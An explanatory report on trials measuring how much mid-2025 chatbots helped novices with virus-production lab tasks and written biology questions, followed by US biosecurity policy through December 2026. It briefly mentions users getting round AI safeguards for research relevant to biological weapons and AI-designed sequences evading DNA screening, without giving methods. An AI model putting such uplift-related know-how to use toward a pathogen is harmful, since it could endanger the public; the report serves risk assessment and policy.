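*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The few earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

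Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned the 153 participants to two groups: 77 could use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using chatbots. The chatbot group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automated filters that normally block dangerous requests.

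Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials, including a virus that does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

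Staff taught participants laboratory safety but no techniques. Participants received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of which were irrelevant. They could try as often as they liked, but they could not ask anyone for help, even by email or on a forum. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers had registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not switch to one with more favourable results afterwards.

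### Nine successes among 153 people

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, or 5.2%. Five of the 76 with only the internet did so, or 6.6%. Dividing one rate by the other gives the risk ratio:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79.

By this estimate, people with chatbots were about a fifth less likely to succeed. But if just two more of them had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and chatbots would have appeared to help.

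If chatbots made no difference, each of the nine successes would be about equally likely to come from either group, and the chatbot group would get at least four of them about three times in four (p = 0.759). The result is therefore what you would expect from luck alone, but you might well see it even if chatbots had a moderate effect.

A confidence interval shows how large that effect could be. The usual textbook method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error (a measure of how far luck could shift it) is roughly

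√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

The 95% interval is then

0.79 × e^(±1.96 × 0.65), or about 0.22 to 2.8.

Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got a range of 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. If the true success rate with only the internet is 6.6%, the rate with chatbots could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

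Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 1/4 and 1/5 in the formula, whose denominators are the numbers of successes. The number of participants has little effect by itself. A trial ten times larger with the same success rates would have had 90 successes, and the textbook interval would have shrunk to about 0.53 to 1.18, which would have been good evidence against a large benefit.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They chose the size of the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed with only the internet and 40% with chatbots. Biology experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual success rate was so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

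The forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed in both groups, and they expected a large gap between the groups that did not appear. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also thought it useful to finally have a baseline for novices, because people had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI.

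### Further progress, but few completions

The results for individual tasks look better for chatbots. The table uses the rounded figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

| Task | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
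| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). People with chatbots also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with chatbots succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. This result is suggestive, but the researchers made several such comparisons without using a stricter threshold for significance.

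In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. The upper limit matches the one from the raw counts only by coincidence. Under the model, the probability that chatbots gave any benefit was about 86%.

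For completing the core tasks, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw counts gave 0.79. The estimate can be higher because the model also uses results from tasks on which more people succeeded. This is reasonable when there are only nine successes, but it works best if chatbots help about equally with different tasks. The participants' conversations suggest that the help was uneven. People got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but had much more trouble getting correct advice about assembling DNA.

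The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The chatbot group was ahead on 21 of them. These leads aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. A model that accounted for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people progress.

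Chatbots probably helped people get started and get further, but the trial was too short or too small to show whether this leads to more completions. Someone who has reached a late stage after eight weeks may finish by week twelve, or may be stuck at the stage that stops nearly everyone.

### Written and computer-based tasks

The other study came from SecureBio, the AI data company Scale AI and their collaborators. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months, using chatbots on alternate tasks. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, some of which involved writing code. Each of them typically did one task, with or without chatbots.

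Participants had an hour and a half for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest problem. Every 30 minutes they submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were. On several tests they had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and the main score gave no partial credit. Random guessing on a list of four would succeed about once in 16 attempts, so low scores were to be expected.

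Zhang and colleagues describe novices with chatbots as 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two accuracy rates. Novices without chatbots were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The researchers report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. That is still a large effect, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect.

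Novices with chatbots also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with chatbots averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without chatbots. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had 90, and the experts could not use chatbots. The comparison therefore does not show how much better experts would do with chatbots.

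Chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, chatbots alone scored about 61%, while novices with chatbots scored 42%. Many participants would have done better by copying the chatbot's answer. Most tried to check what the chatbots told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when different chatbots disagreed.

On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with chatbots scored 27.8%, while the best chatbot alone scored 21.1%. The researchers took this as a sign that people and chatbots can achieve more together on open-ended problems. This is weak support for the idea, because a few participants had found the questions online and the researchers stopped that test early.

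Chatbots helped novices on every test except the longest problem, where those with chatbots scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that was not significant. All of them had received the main scientific paper on the subject at the start, and the researchers suspect that this removed the chatbots' biggest advantage, finding the right information. Part of the instructions was also missing, which makes the result less reliable, but the explanation fits the old criticism that chatbots mostly save people a search. On the other tests, novices without a chatbot did much worse even though they had the whole internet and up to several hours. That is better evidence than anyone had in 2023 that chatbots give beginners something they can't readily find themselves.

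The exact size of the effect may not hold for novices in general, because most of the written answers came from ten people and some participants had experience of testing chatbots. The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, but this figure comes from an automated analysis of written comments, which would miss anyone who had trouble and did not mention it. A question about laboratory practice is also much less likely to trigger a safeguard than an open request for help with a weapon.

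### Why good answers did not produce good experiments

Both results can be right, because they measure different things. A written question presents a problem that somebody has already identified and clearly described. In the laboratory, novices had to identify and describe the problem themselves, then act on the answer. The scoring also differs, since a wrong answer on a written test loses only the marks for that question, while failing any one of the three core laboratory tasks meant failing the main measure.

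The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, and some results of the laboratory trial support it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. People in the chatbot group lost some confidence in chatbots between the second week and the eighth, while those without chatbots became more convinced that they were missing out.

But the need for manual skill did not fully explain which tasks most people failed. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Only 18% of that group assembled the DNA, a task that also involved choosing the right pieces and supplies. Chatbots often recommended the wrong ones, although they should have been good at that kind of selection. People with chatbots first requested materials sooner, but they were about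 as likely as the others to request the right ones.

SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the chatbots often gave incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that chatbot advice had become more accurate by 2026.

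This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, which is that novices failed only because words cannot teach manual skill, so better chatbots would make little difference. If the novices failed partly because the chatbots gave wrong advice, newer models could remove some of the difficulty. The reanalysis does not show how much, because nobody has yet given the better advice to a new group of novices. Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners can't tell good advice from bad also matters less as the share of bad advice falls.

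Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that people in biosecurity rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. They think basic laboratory skills would be enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. Many novices succeeded at growing cells, which gives this some support. But 144 of the 153 novices failed to complete three core tasks, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Inexperience was a real obstacle in 2025, but it would be unwise to count on it remaining one.

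How people used the chatbots may also have affected the results. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a chatbot work out what had gone wrong. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, which suggests that poor use was not the whole explanation. Getting good advice from a chatbot may take skill as well as more messages, and four hours of training may not be enough to teach that skill.

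### Skilled users, longer projects and newer models

Neither study provides much evidence about people who already have training. They might gain far more from a chatbot than beginners do, or they might gain little because they need less help. There are many more novices than trained biologists, so even a small improvement among novices could matter. But someone with partial training may need help with only one or two steps. METR notes that trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to design, partly because success is difficult to define when the work is new.

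The average may not be the most useful figure, even for novices. In the internet-only group, nine people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, probably only one or two people would have done both, but at least five did. A few able people seem to have done well at everything. Someone planning an attack may not resemble the average volunteer, and a trial with only nine full successes can't show how much chatbots help the most capable people.

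The conditions in the laboratory trial probably made the work easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid attention or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they worked alone, for four hours a day, with no homework and no outside advice. A determined group could divide the work, ask an expert under some pretext and keep going for a year. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

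The best models in late 2026 are far stronger than those in either study, so the laboratory result does not estimate what a novice could do with them. Hong and colleagues also warned against using it as a worst case. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer laboratory trial of comparable size, although Active Site intends to repeat its own.

Evidence from real use is also limited. Anthropic's September 2026 report on scientists who got round its safeguards covered five cases of research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, but it did not allege harmful intent (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Such cases have no comparison group, so they can't show what the same people would have achieved with a search engine.

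Automation could eventually make it easier to turn a good answer from a chatbot into a successful experiment. In November 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that users of such a laboratory need less practical skill. But people still built AutoDNA, prepared and restocked its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals, and the scientists did not test whether novices could use the system for dangerous work. For now, AutoDNA shifts much of the expertise from users to the people who run the laboratory, who can therefore check what users request.

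More trials would help, and they are not especially expensive. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. The written test LAB-Bench cost an estimated $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test $0.4 million. Finding people who can run more trials is a bigger problem than the cost. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory.

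No company is likely to hold back every new model for a year, so Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker written tests in between. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could tighten the safeguards. He wants companies to have those safeguards ready beforehand, because they take months to build. The plan seems workable for a closed model if a few months of extra risk are tolerable. Righetti acknowledges that it does not work for irreversible releases, and publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

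## The order's revocation and what replaced it

Righetti's plan relies on developers to tighten their safeguards if a trial goes badly. No federal rule has required them even to report the result since 20 January 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14148. That order revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order. Trump then brought back a stricter form of the AI order's rules on buying DNA, while voluntary arrangements that mostly concern cyberattacks replaced the reporting duty on AI developers.

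### The reasons for the revocation

Order 14148 gave no reasons specific to the AI order for revoking it. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party had promised to repeal the AI order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. Under the new order, officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that goal. The White House had 180 days to write an action plan. In a fact sheet on the new order, the White House said Biden had put unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies.

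That complaint is hard to support for the reporting duty. Commerce had expected at most 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours or so a year on it. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time at a large technology firm. An opponent could more reasonably worry that an agency that reads safety results every quarter might eventually want the power to act on them.

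Trump targeted regulation of the AI industry in both orders, and in neither did he dispute that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Biden's order had included DNA screening largely because it was associated with AI.

### DNA screening returns in an order about biology

Executive Order 14292, issued on 5 May 2025, addressed screening again, though its main subject was "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. The new version was to encourage suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening; Biden's order had used the same three adjectives. EBRC's *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025) quotes the passage and strongly supports it.

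Screening had support in both parties. Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter, led by Representative Julia Brownley, urging the White House to make screening standards mandatory, according to ARI (2026), a briefing from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Order 14292 went further than Biden's by attaching penalties to the purchasing condition and asking for a strategy to extend screening to work that lacks federal funding, including a proposal for legislation if existing powers were not enough.

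*America's AI Action Plan*, which order 14179 had requested, came out on 23 July 2025. It is mostly about building AI faster, but it has a short section on biosecurity. It recommends that every institution with federal research money use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' own statements. Critics of the 2024 framework had objected to that reliance. The plan also proposes a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. For AI models, it calls for the government's testing centre and the national security agencies to keep their evaluations up to date, but it puts no duty on developers.

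The 90-day deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without a new framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* says the order left it unclear which standards applied. The confusion lasted well into the next year. On 24 June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it was considering tighter rules on synthetic DNA and what further authority it needed from Congress. The old framework's stricter stage was due on 13 October 2026. By then, the government had been promising a replacement for 17 months.

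The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration has returned to biosecurity, years after cutting the offices that dealt with it, because of growing fear of AI-assisted attacks.

### How the November 2026 policy works

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It divides the work among several bodies:

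1. NIST writes the standards for screening and maintains the list of sequences of concern, along with the algorithm for identifying them. It also tests "screeners", the services that compare orders with the list.
2. A supplier sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that NIST has verified. It also checks who the customer is, reports flagged orders and keeps its records for at least eight years.
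3. HHS works with the Department of Agriculture to publish a list of the companies that meet these conditions. The policy calls them "Adherent Suppliers".
4. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through a partner, buys synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies on that list.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for themselves. Now NIST will red-team both screeners and suppliers. Biden gave a similar job to the Department of Homeland Security, which never finished it. Suppliers had also long requested a government list of sequences like the one now planned, though NIST must still decide how widely to share it.

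The eight-year period for keeping records restores the 2010 recommendation, but other changes are new. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concern they can't resolve. CITI Program says a provider, a manufacturer and an outside vendor can also meet the requirements jointly. This should help small companies, which could hire a verified screener instead of building their own system.

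The rules for benchtop synthesizers are much tighter than those of 2024. A machine must now block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed only under conditions that NIST has verified.

Penalties fall mainly on the buyers. The policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a laboratory that breaks the rules while drawing on its grant risks a fraud case. It can also lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will probably want a central office to approve DNA purchases. A supplier that breaks the rules presumably loses its place on the list and its federally funded customers.

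The requirements phase in over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. The 2024 framework had set October 2026 as the date for screening stretches of 50 nucleotides, a year earlier than the replacement does. But under the new policy, someone other than the supplier will check that the screening works. Suppliers still have adjustments to make, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium has yet to decide how the policy fits with its own protocol.

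### Praise, coverage and funding

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises for Chinese readers what several biosecurity experts told *Science* about the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped test suppliers in 2024, welcomes the policy and expects it to make misuse harder, but thinks some of its wording is vague.

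Esvelt's larger reservation is that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. He hopes it will lead companies to screen every customer, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get DNA for an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is less willing to count on this. The policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but gives them no way to do so. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and the policy's preamble says that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

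Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points to other limits. The policy applies only in the United States, and its rules for benchtop machines cover new ones, not the many already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

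Funding is the more urgent problem because much of the policy depends on NIST. Until NIST writes its standards and tests the screeners, suppliers will have no verified screener to send orders to, and researchers will have no approved company to buy from. Yet the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy observes that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST falls behind, the White House will have to postpone the purchasing rule or accept suppliers' own statements for longer. Accepting those statements would bring back the main weakness of the 2024 framework. Esvelt also expects a large increase in work for the biosafety officers at research institutions.

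A later president could also rewrite the policy, which already calls for a review at least every four years. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in 2025 that "policy whiplash between administrations" would give suppliers less reason to invest in screening. Companies experienced some of this instability in the 18 months between order 14292 and the new policy.

### The campaign for a screening law

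A law could address both coverage and funding, since Congress can regulate every sale in the country and pay NIST to check compliance. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter on 3 June 2026. The letter asked Congress to require screening for orders of synthetic nucleic acids and for the equipment used to make them. According to FAI, the signatories included Nobel laureates and the heads of American DNA manufacturers and of four AI companies.

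Christine Wormuth, who leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said she signed partly because chatbots have improved and now outscore many virologists with doctorates on questions about practical laboratory skills. Her argument doesn't depend on how well those scores predict performance in the laboratory. A check at the point of sale becomes more valuable if chatbots help people a great deal, but it still guards against someone who learned virology at university even if chatbots help very little.

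The AI companies' support deserves a little caution, because the heads of four AI companies were asking Congress to impose duties on other firms, those that sell DNA and synthesizers. They may well be right about screening, but their signatures are not evidence that they would accept comparable rules for themselves. The DNA companies' support is more telling because they would bear the cost. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), the head of one such company says that firms do not usually ask the government to regulate them, but suppliers of synthetic DNA do.

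The DNA companies' commercial interest in a universal rule raises concerns about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep smaller rivals out. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) responds that the market is competitive and fragmented, that cheap screening tools exist, and that regulators can adapt the standards to different kinds of business. These are good reasons to expect that small firms could afford the software, but weaker evidence that they could afford the trained staff needed to follow up suspicious orders, which cost more. The report also argues that a mandate would add little for companies that serve federally funded researchers, because order 14292 already required them to screen. This argument is stronger now than it was in February 2026, when the replacement rules were still nine months away.

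Both chambers have bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in each and wants their sponsors to merge them. The merged bill it prefers would require verified screening and customer checks from every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer had federal money. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which Wittmann and colleagues showed in 2025 can evade screening.

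The bills have little time left in their present form, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is therefore aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Mehta and Hopkins name gridlock in Congress among the main obstacles, despite the unusual agreement between the parties and the industry. They also describe parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. These efforts matter even if Congress acts, because an American law would not bind a foreign supplier with no American customers.

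Screening is one of many subjects of proposed legislation on biosecurity and AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers such proposals in about 15 pages of an appendix. The Congressional Research Service highlights three bills from the 119th Congress. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards that make biological data ready for use in AI models. S. 3952 is mainly about AI research and innovation but includes measures against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. S. 4363 concerns the next national assessment of biological threats, which Congress could direct to examine engineered biology. S. 4069 would help people build better biological models, and none of the three bills appears to revive Biden's reporting duty.

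### The July 2026 policy on risky research

Order 14292 also required OSTP to revise or replace a 2024 policy on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The White House released the new version, the United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, set out its principles in an opinion article that Nextgov quotes. Besides ruling out some research, the government wants everyone in biomedical research to assess and monitor risks, and will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting them.

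The policy covers plans to make a dangerous agent from a computer design, but not most purely computational work. Officials have sensible reasons for this limit. A design may not work, as most of the AI-written phage genomes did not, and an ordinary protein model has far more medical uses than harmful ones. A rule against computational work would also be hard to enforce on anyone with a laptop. But the policy governs only work in laboratories that a funder already supervises. It does not stop someone from publishing a capable model that anyone can download, including people no funder supervises.

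Scientists had mixed reactions to the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared its vague wording would complicate the rules instead of clarifying them. Vagueness is a particular problem for computational biologists, who need to know in advance whether an experiment will turn an unrestricted project into a prohibited one.

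### From compulsory reports to voluntary review

Nothing comparable replaced the reporting duty. Since the revocation, Commerce does not appear to have finalized its proposed rule on quarterly reporting or sent out the separate survey it promised for biological models.

The government continued to test AI models after the order was revoked. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI still tests models through voluntary agreements, but the public sees little of the results. Its published evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from September 2025, covered performance, cost, security and censorship, and reported no tests of help with biological weapons.

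On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his main order on the security of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's review process. Officials first develop classified tests to decide whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government 30 days to examine it before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order requires no licence or approval.

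Whether a model is "covered" depends on its cyber capability, so a chatbot that was excellent at biology but poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. In practice the leading chatbots tend to be good at both, and the government may see most of them early. A specialised protein or genome model would almost certainly not be covered, however capable it became. Officials from the National Security Agency, the Defense Department, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House design the tests, and none is from a health agency. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the order's tasks does not include a biological one.

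The same analysts say the review could fail if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. They add that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not make the results public or include every leading company.

Cooperation under order 14409 is voluntary, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials were evidently prepared to compel developers once a model alarmed them. A developer might reasonably prefer a reporting rule it could plan for.

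### California and New York

Two states have passed laws that fill part of the gap. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as the general threshold in Biden's order, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

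Those companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require the model to pass a test. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

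The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. California law thus includes a version of the comparison with the internet. The exclusion seems fair for facts that anyone can look up. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that combines public facts and corrects a user's mistakes, since novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues mostly failed when they had the whole internet but no chatbot.

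New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it follows the California law closely, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines that rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Both laws apply to the largest general models. The biological model Evo 2, for example, is far below their threshold, and neither state set a lower threshold for biological models. The laws' future is also uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them with a federal law.

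### Should developers have a legal duty?

Some developers say they would accept one. The framework that Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026 covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research and development. According to the Congressional Research Service, it includes both obligations for developers and measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats. OpenAI published a governance framework in May that covers CBRN risks, but it describes the company's own procedures. In Congress, H.R. 6356 would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act outlines security testing for the most capable models.

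Supporters of voluntary measures can point out that tests go out of date quickly. A law written around the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, would have left companies running a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Voluntary arrangements have also led to government access to models before release and stricter safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The largest laboratory trial found no clear increase in the number of novices who finished the work. A requirement on American developers would not apply to open-weight models from abroad.

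Most of these objections are to fixed tests or a licensing system, and they have much less force against a duty to report. Officials could change the questions as tests improved, as Commerce had planned to do. Even if the risk is still small, the government needs results from successive models to know whether it is growing. A company that gets an alarming result also has the most reason to withhold it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 count of human uplift trials suggests that voluntary effort can be uneven.

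The administration's treatment of DNA suppliers also complicates the case for a voluntary approach to AI. Officials decided that a signed statement from a company that sells DNA was not enough, and put NIST in charge of checking. They still accept something close to a signed statement from companies that sell access to the most capable AI models. The difference is partly practical. The government can use research grants to influence DNA suppliers but has no similar influence over AI developers, and it is easier to test whether software recognises a listed sequence than whether a chatbot would help a terrorist. That difficulty is a reason to be modest about what a rule could require, but it doesn't explain why companies should be free to withhold the results they already have.

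A duty to report would still not let officials delay a release, and it would suit chatbots better than specialised biological tools.

### The order's requests in December 2026

| Request in the 2023 order | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest AI models | No federal duty. Order 14409 offers voluntary review based on cyber capability; California requires published frameworks and incident reports, and New York is due to follow in January 2027 |
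| Reports on biological models above 10²³ operations | Gone, with no federal replacement and no equivalent in the two state laws |
| Guidance on red-teaming and misuse | Second draft dates from January 2025; NIST does not appear to have issued a final version |
| Government tools for testing models | CAISI tests models by voluntary agreement, with biology in its remit; order 14409 adds classified cyber tests |
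| Framework for DNA synthesis screening | Replaced by the stricter policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| Purchasing condition on federal research money | Kept and strengthened, with loss of funding for violations; private buyers remain outside it |
| Technical standards for screening | Now a central duty of NIST, if it gets the money |
| Stress tests of screening | Passed from Homeland Security to NIST, which will red-team screeners and suppliers |
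| Homeland Security report on CBRN threats | Published in June 2024; its recommendations were never binding |
| National Academies study of AI and biology | Published in March 2025 |
| Report on open-weight models | Published in July 2024; the government still does not restrict such models in general, and the AI Action Plan encourages them |
| Security reviews of federal data | The instruction lapsed two days before the agencies' reviews were due |
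| National security memorandum on AI | Biden signed one in October 2024; Trump issued his own, on adopting and securing AI, in June 2026 |
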